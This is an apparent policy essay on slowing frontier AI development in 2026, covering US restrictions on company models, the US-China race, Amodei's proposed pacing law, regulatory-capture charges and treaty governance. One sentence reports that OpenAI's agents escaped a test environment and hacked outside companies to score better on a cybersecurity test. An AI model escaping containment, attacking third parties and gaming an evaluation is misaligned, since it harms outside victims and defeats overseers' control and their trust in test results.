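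The US government has already shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Fortune reports that the legal basis in Anthropic's case was export controls. Officials delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made the company divide it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models. A company that trains a model in America for its own engineers may not be exporting anything, so a limit on training would probably need a new statute.

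The main argument against the United States slowing down alone is that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company reached the same level. They thought a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The gap may have changed since then. Chinese companies may also slow down somewhat if they have no newer American models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much.

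*Agreements Have a Clock* warns that slowing AI development at home can increase global risk, for example if a narrower gap makes both countries think they could win a race. But a country that already has a working inspection system at home has something to offer in negotiations. AI Frontiers expects China to have a strong incentive to agree if the United States slowed its own companies and then proposed mutual inspections.

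Companies face the same problem with one another. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why that is hard for any company to do alone. A company that slows down loses customers to its rivals unless they slow down too.

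In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately, with third parties to verify it, because governments were moving too slowly. Such a pact might break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Governments could remove this legal obstacle through a statute or official approval, without any new technology.

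On 12 September, Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow down. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed by that night, and the companies wanted the government to make a slowdown binding on everyone. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

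In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out what American legislation might contain. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

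These measures need no special chips. To see whether engineers were using the new model during the waiting period, evaluators inside a company could check the same logs that foreign inspectors would read under the AI Frontiers proposal. The wait is short but could still use up much of America's lead. If a company built two much stronger models a year and waited 90 days each time, it would lose about six months, the whole lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. In practice it would lose less, because its engineers could keep working without the new model's help.

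David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This means that an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself, typically by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The suspicion is reasonable when the largest companies ask for a law. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take up 0.4 per cent of a $5 billion model budget, but 20 per cent of a $100 million one.

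The plan fits the accusation only partly. Its rules apply to frontier companies, so most small developers would escape them. The waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models, and it would give followers time to catch up. Mandatory tests and assessments are more likely to protect incumbents, especially if Congress sets the threshold so low that ambitious newcomers have to comply. Opponents of pacing have commercial interests too. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales to companies racing to build larger data centres.

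The power that pacing would give governments is a bigger worry. An official who can block a training run can also threaten to block it for other reasons, such as a company's refusal to work for the military or its support for politicians the official opposes. Fortune reports that the Trump administration restricted and released frontier models in the summer of 2026 with few rules and little transparency. A pacing law that confirmed this discretion without limiting it would make it permanent. Congress could require officials to publish their reasons, let companies appeal to a court and make the powers expire unless it renewed them.

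Those safeguards would be hard to apply to an international regime. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a council initially made up of only the United States and China would govern the agreement, and monitors would oversee every coalition cluster worth more than about half a million dollars. Other countries could join, but most would have no vote on the council. If the council refused to approve a training run by a company in Brazil or India, the company would have no obvious court to turn to, and its government would have the same objection to depending on foreign permission that American allies raised against the Diffusion Rule.
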